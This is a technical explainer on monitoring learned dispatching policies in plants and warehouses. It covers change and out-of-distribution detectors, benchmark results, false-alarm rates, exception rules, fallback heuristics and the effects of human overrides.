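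The team's own change detector found all four changes, 10 to 50 records late, and took longest to find the failure. But it couldn't tell the failure from a new product either. The system therefore shows an expert how each sensor's influence on the anomaly model has changed, and the expert decides. The test was a single run with abrupt changes, and the team says gradual shifts remain an unsolved problem. The team also warns that a model that adapts automatically could learn to treat a failure as normal. Plant staff know about many harmless changes in advance, so software could check each alarm against the production plan and the maintenance calendar before calling anyone.

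### Late and ambiguous results

Throughput and lateness are results that matter to the plant, but a job's lateness is known only when it finishes. If the policy keeps passing over job B in the four-job queue, B is overdue from hour 7 but enters the average lateness of finished jobs only at hour 20. Until then, this average makes the policy look better than it is. The plant should therefore also track how long unfinished jobs have been overdue.

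Oda found that when the correct answers arrived 1,000 records late, a changed rule was detected 2,300 records after the change instead of 1,300. The delay did not affect detection of changed inputs. Inputs and actions can therefore give an early warning, which later results confirm or refute. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that relying on a single detection method leaves unknown blind spots.

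Results also depend on demand. A fall in throughput may mean that fewer goods arrived, that machines have slowed down or that the policy is choosing badly. To separate these causes, engineers can replay the hour's actual arrivals and recorded breakdowns in a simulator, once with the policy and once with the old heuristic. Here are three invented hours with the same actual throughput, after a normal hour for comparison:

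| | Actual | Simulator with policy | Simulator with heuristic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 4550 | 4560 | 4510 | – |
| Hour A | 4300 | 4310 | 4260 | Low demand |
| Hour B | 4300 | 4550 | 4500 | Slower equipment or another change in the plant |
| Hour C | 4300 | 4310 | 4400 | A policy that handles these conditions badly |

In hour A, the simulated results for both the learned policy and the heuristic fall along with the actual result. In hour B, the plant performs well below what the simulator predicts for the same policy. In hour C, the simulator is accurate, but the heuristic would have done better. One such hour could be due to chance, so engineers would repeat each simulation with different random events and track the differences over time.

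The differences can also go into a CUSUM. If the simulator accounted for enough of the variation in demand to reduce their standard deviation from 62 to 31, a fall of 62 pallets an hour would be two standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart would detect the fall in about 4 hours on average instead of 10.4, without more false alarms.

This comparison depends on the simulator. After an hour like B, engineers would have to find what had changed in the plant, correct the simulator and run both dispatchers again before deciding whether the policy needs retraining.

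## Recognising single situations unlike the training data

Tests for drift need hours or weeks of data, but a dispatcher has to decide from one snapshot. That snapshot can be unlike anything in the training data even when the week's averages look normal. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution (OOD) state. Ideally, a plant would recognise an OOD state before carrying out the policy's choice, and the obvious check is the policy's own confidence.

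### Why confidence is a weak warning

Many neural networks consist of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that classifiers of this kind are almost always highly confident far from their training data. A policy that picks a destination with softmax has the same form as a classifier, so it has the same weakness.

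A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the inputs. If an input keeps growing in one direction, the network eventually stays in a single region, as *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains. From there on, the scores follow straight lines. Two lines with different slopes move apart without limit, and softmax turns the growing gap into near-certainty. Here is an example with two storage points whose scores move apart in proportion to the load:

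| Load | Gap between the scores | Probability of the preferred point |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 times normal | 1.5 | 82% |
| 10 times normal | 5.0 | 99.3% |

The policy is most certain at a load it has never met.

This result concerns extreme inputs, which a range check would often catch. With an unusual combination of ordinary values, the network may be either unsure or confident, because standard training adjusts its probabilities only in the states it visits.

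*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) proposes using the policy's entropy to detect states unlike the training data. Entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The method assumes that training lowers entropy in familiar states, so high entropy suggests an unfamiliar one. In dispatching, however, entropy is also high when two storage points are equally good, which would cause a false alarm. Action masks also distort entropy. If the mask permits only one destination, entropy is zero however unfamiliar the state is.

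### Four kinds of score

Other detectors calculate a separate score, which should be higher when the situation is more unusual.

**Distance from the training states.** The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state x lies from the average training state μ, taking into account how the fields normally vary together. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give its squared form as

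D² = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training states. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable when some fields almost determine others.

Suppose the pallet counts of two loops have a correlation of 0.9, because both loops are busy at midday and quiet at night. If both counts are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² is 2.4. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, D² is 45, even though each count on its own is within its normal range.

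The distance is less sensitive to a single odd field when there are many fields. With 44 independent, normally distributed fields, D² averages 44 and exceeds 69 in 1% of ordinary states. One field three standard deviations from its mean raises the expected D² only to about 52. The formula also assumes that the training states form one roughly elliptical cloud. If a plant has a day pattern and a night pattern, a state halfway between them may be close to μ even though it never occurred.

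**Disagreement within an ensemble.** Engineers train several models on different random samples of the same log and compare their predictions. In a familiar state, five models might predict queues of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5 pallets at a storage point, with a variance of 0.16. In an unfamiliar state, they might predict 2, 9, 5, 12 and 4, with a variance of 13. A high variance can reveal states with few similar examples in the training data. But the models share their data and design, so they can all make the same mistake. The variance would not reveal this, because it doesn't compare the predictions with what happens next in the plant.

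**Error in predicting the next state.** A dynamics model learns which state normally follows a given state and action. PEDM, a widely tested detector of this kind, uses an ensemble of networks that each draw several possible next states. Its score is the squared error of the closest draw:

z = min ‖s_(t+1) − ŝ_(t+1)‖²

A normal random event, such as an order arriving, therefore gets a low score if at least one draw included it. Lee and colleagues note that crowding between loops on the Hitachi conveyor can override a dispatching decision. So the model must also learn that a command doesn't always take effect.

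This score can detect a change in the plant's response, but only after the policy has acted. It can also miss faults that change each step only slightly. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) averages the error over several predicted steps and also checks errors in the predicted reward. It assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the dynamics model is, since both learned from the same data. That is plausible, but a policy can still choose well when the next state is hard to predict.

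**Surprise in the value estimate.** Many RL methods train a value network V, which estimates the return still to come. The surprise after one step is

δ = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

Suppose V predicts 300 more deliveries before the end of a short period. By the next decision, the conveyor has delivered one pallet and the prediction for the rest of the period is 280. With γ = 1, δ is 1 + 280 − 300 = −19, so the predicted total has fallen by 19 deliveries between one decision and the next.

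This score mainly reflects changes that matter to the reward, so it misses those with no expected effect on it. It also depends on a neural network that may be wrong in unfamiliar states. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) reduces this problem by comparing the current estimate with one from several steps earlier, when the state was probably still familiar. A low value alone is ambiguous. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), agents had to continue from states that other agents had reached. Value estimates were lower where the agents went on to fail, but also far below normal in unfamiliar states where they succeeded.

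A Decision Transformer has no value network, so Hitachi's offline models would need a separate one for this score.

### Three faults on the conveyor

The scores should respond differently to the following faults. These are expectations from how the scores work, not test results.

| Fault | Distance | Ensemble disagreement | Next-state error | Value surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counter at storage point 7 drops from 6 to 0 and stays there | Detects it only if 0 is odd given the other counts | Uncertain | High at the drop, then low | May be positive at first, because the point looks free |
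| Staff close a loop, which empties while the other loops have normal counts | High | Probably high | Depends on whether the model has learned how such states develop | Probably negative |
| All counts are familiar, but pallets move 10% more slowly | Normal | Normal | Slightly high at each step | Slightly negative over time |

The combination of counts reveals the closed loop. An action mask can keep the policy from sending pallets to that loop, but the policy still has to distribute them over the remaining loops in a state that may not have occurred in training. If staff record the closure in the WMS, the plant doesn't need a detector to find it.

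A score that depends only on the state s has the same value in two plants where s is the same, even if the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) differ. Such a score cannot detect the slow pallets, because none of the 44 inputs that Lee and colleagues list for the conveyor measures speed.

A single transition provides very little evidence. If a journey normally takes 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 15, a journey of 66 seconds is ordinary. But the average of 100 independent journeys has a standard error of only 1.5 seconds, so an average of 66 seconds is four standard errors above normal. At 2,100 loads an hour, the conveyor sends out 100 loads in about three minutes. Because one jam delays many pallets, real journeys are not independent, and the detector would need a longer sequence.

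*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes a state that was rare in training from an environment that responds differently.

### From a score to a threshold

A D² of 45 means little until engineers know how often normal states score that high. They can find out from a calibration set, which contains normal states that they did not use to train the detector. Like the p in the martingales of the previous section, a conformal p-value gives the new record's rank, but here only among the calibration states. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use scores that are low for unusual records. For scores that are high for unusual states, the equivalent formula is

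p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. If 9 of 999 normal states score at least as high as the new state, p is 10/1000, or 1%. Raising a warning whenever p is at most 5% limits false alarms to 5% of normal states, whatever score the detector uses.

This limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the plant might have drawn. With any one set, the actual rate may be higher. With 99 independent calibration states, the actual rate's standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, so a rate of 7% would not be unusual. With 999, it is about 0.7 points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that all the p-values depend on the same calibration scores, so an unlucky set affects every later decision.

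Successive snapshots of a conveyor are too similar to count as independent, so the detector needs calibration states from many separate days. These states should also come from periods when the learned policy was in control, because a detector calibrated on the old dispatcher's log may flag states that are normal under the learned policy.

Calibrating the detector on normal data can't guarantee that it will catch a fault, because a fault may produce an ordinary score. Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate of 1 − δ, but that would follow only if abnormal transitions had prediction errors at least as large as normal ones. Their published rule also sets the threshold so low that, with δ at 5%, about 95% of normal errors lie above it, and a single model would flag nearly everything. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, which they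 reduce by requiring all the models in an ensemble to agree.

### Benchmark results

Most comparisons report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), an early benchmark for RL, also measured detection delay and false alarms, which matter more to a plant.

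Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which a policy lands a simulated spacecraft. For each of nine faults, they did 20 runs of 500 steps and introduced the fault a third of the way through. The following results are for the detector with the highest AUROC on each of seven faults.

| Fault | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
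| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Control that sticks | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45 |
| Larger movements at each step | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 |
| The same change, introduced gradually | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 |
| Changed response to one action only | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 |

A delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm before the end of the run. PEDM was the best detector for the last four faults. It was so slow because its alarm threshold was set at the highest score in the validation data. The false-alarm column instead uses the threshold that would detect 95% of abnormal moments, so no single threshold produced the results in both columns.

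The result for delayed observations matters most for a plant, because late messages are common there. Each delayed state occurred a few steps earlier, so it looks normal. Checking the age of the data would be much simpler and more reliable than using any of these detectors.

Mittag and colleagues also found that the usual evaluation, which compares a detector's scores before and after a fault, overstates how well some detectors work. Scores can rise towards the end of a run even if nothing is wrong, so the comparison partly measures elapsed time. When the team compared each faulty run with a healthy run at the same step, the AUROC of one detector fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

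*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a larger study by the same team, covered 15 detectors and six simulated tasks, with ten policies per task. The main comparison used four faults: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift and a stuck control.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay, in steps |
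|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI, the team's own method | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |

ACTI uses one model that predicts the next state and another that reconstructs the previous one. It compares their errors with what is normal at that point in a run and averages the result over 20 steps. A version with only the next-state model did about as well and was slightly faster, so the team recommends it.

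The delays make the detectors look better than they are. The team set each detector's threshold so that it raised an alarm on about 5% of healthy steps. Random alarms at that rate would have an average delay of about 20 steps, so some of the quick detections may be luck. The four faults are also among the easier ones to detect. On delayed observations, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68 in the two tasks where the team could test it.

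No kind of score works best for every kind of change. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only each field's average over ten steps and how similar its latest value was to the earlier ones. On a simulated robot arm with sensor noise correlated over two steps, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80, while PEDM's was 0.50 to 0.51. But on four of five severe changes to the arm's actions or physics, PEDM reached 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE only 0.65 to 0.72. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had predicted the result for correlated noise, because such noise may barely change any single transition.

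The faults used in a test can affect the score as much as the choice of detector. Prashant and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.648 for PEDM on LunarLander, where they altered gravity, wind and the policy's actions. In a larger study by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM reached 0.885 on the same game.

### How close these tests are to dispatching

These tasks are mostly simulated games and robots with a fixed list of measurements and one decision per time step. A dispatcher handles queues and random arrivals, decides at irregular intervals, and can have a different number of available jobs each time. A dynamics model for the conveyor would need the time since the last decision as an input. For a policy that represents jobs and machines as a graph, engineers could use the network's internal summary of the graph to measure how far a situation is from the training data, but they would have to test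 whether that summary preserves the features that make a situation unusual.

No one seems to have published a benchmark of OOD detectors on a scheduling or warehouse policy. The closest test may be *DeepADMR* (2023), which monitors a learned policy for routing data through a network of mobile devices and uses the value surprise δ as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. Routing data resembles routing pallets in that each choice affects later congestion, but a network can resend a lost packet far more easily than a warehouse can clear a jam.

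Research nearer to logistics has mainly studied whether a policy still performs well under new conditions. *MixRoute* (2026) tests learned vehicle routing on 179 changes in customer locations and demand. Liu and colleagues at Amazon trained their chute policy to withstand unfamiliar package flows. Neither approach warns the site when a particular state is unfamiliar. In their review of scheduling systems, Liu and colleagues do separately require that the evidence cover the current case before a decision is released. For this they list validation within stated limits, staged introduction, monitoring and revalidation.

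### Why most warnings are false

The Hitachi conveyor makes about 2,100 decisions an hour. Suppose 0.1% of them, or 2.1 an hour, involve a truly unusual state. A detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms produces

- 2.1 × 0.95 ≈ 2 true warnings an hour
- 2,097.9 × 0.05 ≈ 105 false warnings an hour

Only about one warning in 54 is true. At ACTI's false-alarm rate of 12.8%, with 95% detection, there would be about 269 false warnings. For half the warnings to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

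A stricter threshold achieves that rate but catches fewer unusual states. If the scores of normal and unusual states follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector that catches 95% of unusual states at a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 58% at 0.1%. The plant would then get 1.2 true and 2.1 false warnings an hour, and would miss nearly one unusual state an hour.

Another option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false warnings among all warnings. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits this rate on average for conformal p-values from independent records. In a batch of m decisions, it flags those with the k smallest p-values if the largest of these is at most kq/m, where q is the permitted share. To flag two decisions out of 2,100 with q at 10%, both p-values must be at most 0.0095%. The smallest possible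 p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the plant would need about 10,500 independent calibration states. It would also have to wait for the hour to end, so the procedure suits a daily review of the log better than live dispatching.

### Persistence rules and graded responses

Real faults often last, so a plant can wait for several warnings before it reacts. A broken counter, for example, affects every decision until someone repairs it. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur at 0.0125% of decisions (0.05³), or about once every four hours.

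But the conveyor's decisions are 1.7 seconds apart, and the state hardly changes in that time. If a false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring at the next decision, three in a row occur at about 4% of decisions, or about 85 times an hour. Checks a minute apart would be closer to independent, but three of them take two minutes.

In the earlier example of a counter that wrongly reads zero, that two-minute delay could let the incoming points send 70 pallets to storage point 7, far more than it can queue. The same delay makes almost no difference for wear that develops over weeks. A persistence rule also ignores a strange state that lasts for only one decision, however harmful that decision is.

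The study of ACTI measured a similar trade-off. At medium severity, averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time-frames because some changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, are sudden and others are slow. A monitor on a conveyor could warn immediately when a score is extreme, and average scores over a minute and an hour to pick up weaker evidence.

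The response can depend on the strength of the evidence. If the p-value is below 5%, the system might only mark the decision in the log, where 105 false warnings an hour do little harm. A value below 0.1% could trigger an automatic comparison with a second sensor. If warnings persist, the system could alert an operator or switch the plant to another dispatcher.

False warnings do the most harm when they take up people's time. Hitachi's best offline model beat its source heuristic by only 1% in simulation. If software automatically used the heuristic for a random 5% of normal decisions, the expected loss would be roughly 0.05% of throughput, assuming that each decision contributes equally to the gain. If an operator had to investigate those warnings instead, they would get about 105 an hour, or one every 34 seconds.

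## Rules for exceptions, fallback and human override

A warning about an unusual situation is useful only if staff have already decided what the plant should do next. Otherwise an operator has to improvise while the conveyor's incoming points send out another load every 1.7 seconds. Some situations need a written rule, others need a different dispatcher, and in a few a person should be able to overrule both the rule and the dispatcher.

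### Edge cases

For a dispatcher, an edge case is a situation in which the normal sequence of snapshot, policy, mask and command can't produce a workable decision, or in which the right decision depends on information or authority that the policy lacks. An edge case need not be an OOD state. Quality holds, for example, may occur every day and appear throughout the training data but still need a written rule. Conversely, a policy may work well on a mix of orders that wasn't in its training data.

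| Edge case | What a better policy could learn | What needs a written rule |
|---|---|---|
| No admissible action | To keep some storage places free | Where the load waits |
| Blocked lane or deadlock | To spread loads before a loop fills up | Who removes pallets, and in what order |
| Unreadable label | Almost nothing | Which station identifies the goods |
| Quality hold | To plan around the missing job | Who may lift the hold |
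| Urgent order | To fit it in with little delay to other orders | Who may call an order urgent, and how many at once |
| New product | To estimate its needs from similar products | Which default values apply until there are enough data |
| Restart after an outage | To work off the backlog | Which checks come before the first command |
| Lost data | To tolerate a few missing inputs | How old a reading may be before the policy must stop using it |

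Training helps with an exception when a simulator can reproduce it and the policy's inputs describe it. A deadlock meets both conditions. If loop 1 is full of pallets waiting to enter loop 2, and loop 2 is full of pallets waiting to enter loop 1, nothing can move. A policy can learn to avoid that state, but once it occurs, someone has to take pallets off the belt. Training doesn't help with an unreadable label, because the right destination depends on what is in the box, and the policy's inputs don't include that. A policy might learn to guess which quality holds the inspectors will lift, but plant managers don't want it to act on the guess, because the decision belongs to the inspectors.

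### One rule in full

A complete exception rule has six parts. Suppose, for example, that loop 2 of the Hitachi conveyor contains seven of the 20 storage points and a damaged pallet has jammed on its main belt.

| Part | Rule for a blocked loop |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A light barrier on the main belt stays covered for 20 seconds while the motor is running |
| Immediate action | Mask the seven storage points, close the junctions into the loop, and redirect pallets that have not yet entered it |
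| Scope | Loop 2 only; the policy keeps dispatching to loops 1 and 3 |
| Who is told | The conveyor technician, who must act; the shift supervisor and the WMS, for information |
| Time limit | After 15 minutes, the supervisor decides whether to slow the incoming points |
| Condition for return | The technician confirms at the loop that it is clear, and ten test pallets pass; for ten minutes the loop then gets at most a third of new loads |

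A simpler rule would trigger when no load has entered the loop for 30 seconds. About 700 loads an hour go to each loop, so the average gap is five seconds. But if loads enter at random, a 30-second gap occurs by chance about twice an hour. Waiting 60 seconds would reduce the false alarms to about one a week, but a real jam would collect about a dozen loads before the rule took effect. The covered light barrier detects a jam faster and with fewer false alarms.

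The narrow scope is reasonable because the other loops can probably cope for a while. The conveyor normally stores about 2,100 loads an hour and retrieves about 2,450. If each operation takes a storage point 10 seconds, the 20 points are busy 63% of the time. With loop 2 closed, the other 13 points receive all the incoming loads but can retrieve only their own goods, so they are busy about 79% of the time. The rule still needs a time limit, because the closed loop may trap a third of the 500 pallets and the incoming points could run out of empty ones.

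The limit on new loads after reopening prevents a second jam. By then, Loop 2 may have the shortest queues on the conveyor, so a policy that favours short queues could send it nearly every load, in addition to the retrievals that built up during the closure.

### When rules conflict

Two sensible rules can require opposite decisions. In the Applied Materials simulation, changing an implantation machine's energy setting takes two to three hours. A plant with such machines might have one rule that urgent lots run next and another that no machine changes its setting for a single lot. These rules conflict when an urgent lot needs high energy and the only free machine is set to low.

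Changing the setting and changing it back would take about five hours, enough for the machine to process about 20 ordinary lots. If urgent orders always came first, the plant would lose those hours even when a suitable machine was about to become free, but always following the setting rule could make an urgent lot miss its due date while a machine stood idle. Under a better rule, the urgent lot waits if a high-energy machine will be free in time. Otherwise, the urgent order takes precedence and the supervisor approves the change.

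A plant can rank its other rules by how serious a violation would be, starting with harm to people, then breaches of quality and legal holds, damage to equipment, late deliveries and lost throughput. But ranking works only if the plant can accept breaking the lower-ranked rule. Suppose a load on quality hold may go only to a quarantine point, and that point is in the blocked loop. The plant can't ignore the hold or send the load into the jam, so the load needs a place to wait. It can't stay at the incoming point, where the next load arrives in about seven seconds.

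Engineers can look for such conflicts before they happen by triggering each pair of rules together in a simulator. This is feasible because eight rules, one for each edge case in the table above, form only 28 pairs.

### Choosing a fallback heuristic

A fallback controller takes over all dispatching when no single rule is enough, because the policy's server has crashed, its decisions arrive too late or its warnings persist. Hoss and Klarmann suggest falling back to a heuristic or an operator when incoming updates keep cancelling the policy's decisions, but they report no test of the switch. The fallback controller has to keep goods moving as well as keep the plant safe, whereas the verified baseline in a Simplex system only has to keep it safe.

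The obvious fallback is the heuristic the plant used before. Simulated results from Lee and colleagues give an idea of how much throughput each option would lose compared with their best offline model, which had a median of 4,599 pallets an hour.

| Heuristic | Live data it needs | Median hourly throughput | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Pallets heading to and leaving each storage point, pallets assigned to each loop | 4,552 | 47 |
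| Random | None | 4,349 | 250 |
| Medium | Pallets heading to each storage point, pallets assigned to each loop | 4,180 | 419 |
| Low | None | 4,150 | 449 |

High is the best fallback if its data are sound. An unnecessary hour on it would reduce throughput by only about 1%, so the plant can switch early. But if the plant switched because the pallet counters failed, High would use the same false counts. Random dispatching doesn't use the counters, and it beat Medium in normal simulated operation. With a mask for closed or blocked storage points, it could be a decent emergency fallback. A plant might therefore keep both, using High when the policy fails and random dispatching when the data fail.

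The published throughput figures don't measure how the heuristic High performs when it takes over during a jam. High has one limit for the number of pallets assigned to the incoming point's own loop and another for the other loops. If only one limit is exceeded, High avoids that part of the conveyor. If both are exceeded, it considers every storage point again, removes those with too many incoming pallets, and prefers any that remain in the incoming point's loop. In the worst congestion, it may therefore send more pallets into a loop that is already over its limit. If every storage point has too many incoming pallets, the published algorithm gives no destination. The working software presumably has a default for this case, but a plant should find out what it is before relying on the heuristic.

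A better test starts the heuristic from the states in which it would take over. Engineers can save the simulator's state whenever the monitor would have removed the policy, then run the heuristic from each saved state and measure how long the conveyor takes to recover. They should compare that time with the shortest time physically possible. If 150 pallets are waiting for one storage point, clearing them takes 25 minutes at 10 seconds each, whatever the heuristic does with new loads.

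### When to switch: a test in video streaming

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) reports an early experiment on when a learned controller should default to a heuristic. The experiment used video streaming, where software picks the picture quality for each segment of about four seconds. Too high a quality makes the video pause, and too low a quality looks bad. The learned policy was Pensieve, and the fallback was a simple heuristic called Buffer-Based.

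The team had six sets of network data, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six. When training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve beat the heuristic every time. On the 30 mismatched combinations, the heuristic usually did better, and in some cases Pensieve did worse than choosing the quality at random.

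They then added three different triggers for switching to the heuristic:

- unusual recent network speeds, compared with the training data
- disagreement among five policies trained separately on the same data
- disagreement among five value networks

The software did not switch because of isolated odd readings. For unusual network speeds, for example, it switched only after three warnings in a row. To make the comparison fair, the team set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar data. On that data, each version did worse than plain Pensieve but better than the heuristic.

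On unfamiliar data, all three triggers improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. Unusual network speeds were the safest trigger, with the highest average and the best worst-case result. Disagreement among value networks gave the highest single result, probably because it let Pensieve continue in unfamiliar conditions it could handle. Disagreement among policies did much worse, with an average below that of random choice.

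Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five policies disagreed even on familiar data because they had learned different but equally good ways to choose. The team therefore had to set a high threshold for disagreement, so real problems went undetected. The same problem could easily arise in dispatching, where two storage points are often equally good.

The experiment supports the general idea of a fallback, but it is a preliminary result from video streaming. A video player that switches late may start with an empty buffer, which refills once the quality drops, whereas a dispatcher that switches late may face a jam that blocks the routes it needs. The team also gave no rule for returning control to the learned policy. The later Simplex demonstrations on simulated aircraft and robots tested whether switching prevents unsafe states, but not whether a dispatcher's output recovers afterwards.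 The case for a fallback in factories and warehouses therefore still depends more on reasoning than on measurement.

### Handing over control

When the fallback takes over, some of the policy's earlier decisions are still being carried out. If a storage point has three free places and three pallets on the way, a heuristic that uses only the queue will send three more. The fallback therefore needs a list of existing commitments, including pallets on the move, reserved places, released robot routes and machine changes under way.

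When the fallback takes over from the learned policy, it should normally let work that has already started continue and cancel only work that hasn't. If the policy has just begun a change of energy setting that takes two and a half hours, and the fallback finishes the change and then reverses it, the machine loses five hours. The fallback should also reuse the existing command numbers for any retries.

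Returning control to the learned policy can cause problems if the policy uses recent history. Each Hitachi model takes up to 20 past steps as input, which cover a little over two minutes at one decision every seven seconds. Just after a fallback, those steps contain the heuristic's decisions. This should be harmless for a model trained on that heuristic's log, but for a model trained on a different dispatcher's log, the history might be unlike its training data, and the first decisions after the return could be poor.

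### Preventing repeated switching

If the plant uses the same threshold for leaving the policy and returning to it, control can switch back and forth repeatedly between the policy and the heuristic. Suppose the monitor calculates the share of decisions flagged as unusual in each minute. In the table, the single-threshold rule uses the heuristic whenever the share is above 20%. The two-threshold rule also switches to the heuristic above 20%, but returns to the policy only after two consecutive minutes below 10%.

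| Minute | Decisions flagged | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | Policy | Policy |
| 2 | 22% | Heuristic | Heuristic |
| 3 | 18% | Policy | Heuristic |
| 4 | 21% | Heuristic | Heuristic |
| 5 | 17% | Policy | Heuristic |
| 6 | 23% | Heuristic | Heuristic |
| 7 | 9% | Policy | Heuristic |
| 8 | 8% | Policy | Policy |

Using two thresholds instead of one cuts the number of switches in eight minutes from six to two. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis. A wider gap or a longer wait makes control steadier but keeps the heuristic running for longer, which lowers performance only slightly if the heuristic is nearly as good as the policy.

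Hysteresis can't prevent a slower cycle in which the policy causes the problem. The policy fills a loop, the monitor switches to the heuristic, the heuristic clears the loop, and the policy returns and fills it again. Each return meets the conditions for switching back because the plant looks normal by then. Limiting the number of switches can break this cycle. For instance, after the third switch in a shift, the heuristic could stay in control until an engineer has found the cause.

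### When people override the system

Staff also depart from a dispatcher's decisions on their own initiative. FabTime describes a simple way to measure this in chip plants, by averaging the dispatch-list positions of the lots that operators actually run. An average of 1 means they always take the top lot, and 3 means they take the third on average. FabTime had seen no published results on what counts as a good value. *Case Study on Operator Compliance to Scheduling Decisions in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that compliance strongly affects a plant's performance, and that developers often neglect it.

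The measure doesn't reveal whether the operators were right. The best evidence on that comes from other kinds of decisions.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packing at Alibaba warehouses, where an algorithm told workers which items to put in which box and in what order. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and those packages took longer to pack. The team distinguishes information deviations, in which the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution, from complexity deviations, in which the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instruction exactly. For example, the items may fit the chosen box only in one awkward arrangement.

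The team trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to prescribe a larger box for those packages from the start instead of trying to enforce the original instructions. In a randomised experiment, the share of these packages that workers moved to a still larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. According to WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), larger boxes may cost more in material, but the savings from fewer delays are greater.

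The experiment compared two algorithms, so it doesn't measure what would happen if workers had to follow every instruction. For dispatching, it suggests that repeated overrides can reveal a fault in the system. If forklift drivers keep refusing to take heavy pallets to one storage point, the plant should find out why and perhaps add the reason to the action mask.

Two retail studies measured the effect of overrides directly. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, merchants at a seller of car parts could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Growing products may have had less relevant sales history, which would make the merchants' own knowledge more valuable.

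*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override them. In the first, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, the team randomly blocked overrides that a company metric predicted would do badly, and this raised profits. In the second, which covered about 650,000 products, the team blocked overrides of every kind. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit, because some of those overrides were good. The overrides that were predicted to do best did increase profits.

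Blocking selected overrides therefore worked better than banning them all. A warehouse could copy the method by simulating both the operator's and the policy's choices before accepting an override. But the simulator uses roughly the same data as the policy. If an operator diverts a pallet because a drum on it is leaking, and no sensor has recorded the leak, the simulation will rate a good override as bad. The check should therefore warn the operator and prompt for a reason, but never delay a stop.

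*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research on forecasts at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when data were scarce or uncertainty was high. Their overrides made forecasts worse when they gave in to pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. The same problem can arise when a production manager is able to move a favourite customer's order up the queue.

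### The dispute over Amazon's staffing software

Incentives are also part of a dispute at Amazon, which is testing software that decides where warehouse staff should work. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes managers who ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to turn off the automation and found ways around it. Some wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect output there. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, based on the same reporting, adds that managers thought the software missed urgent needs and ignored differences between individual employees.

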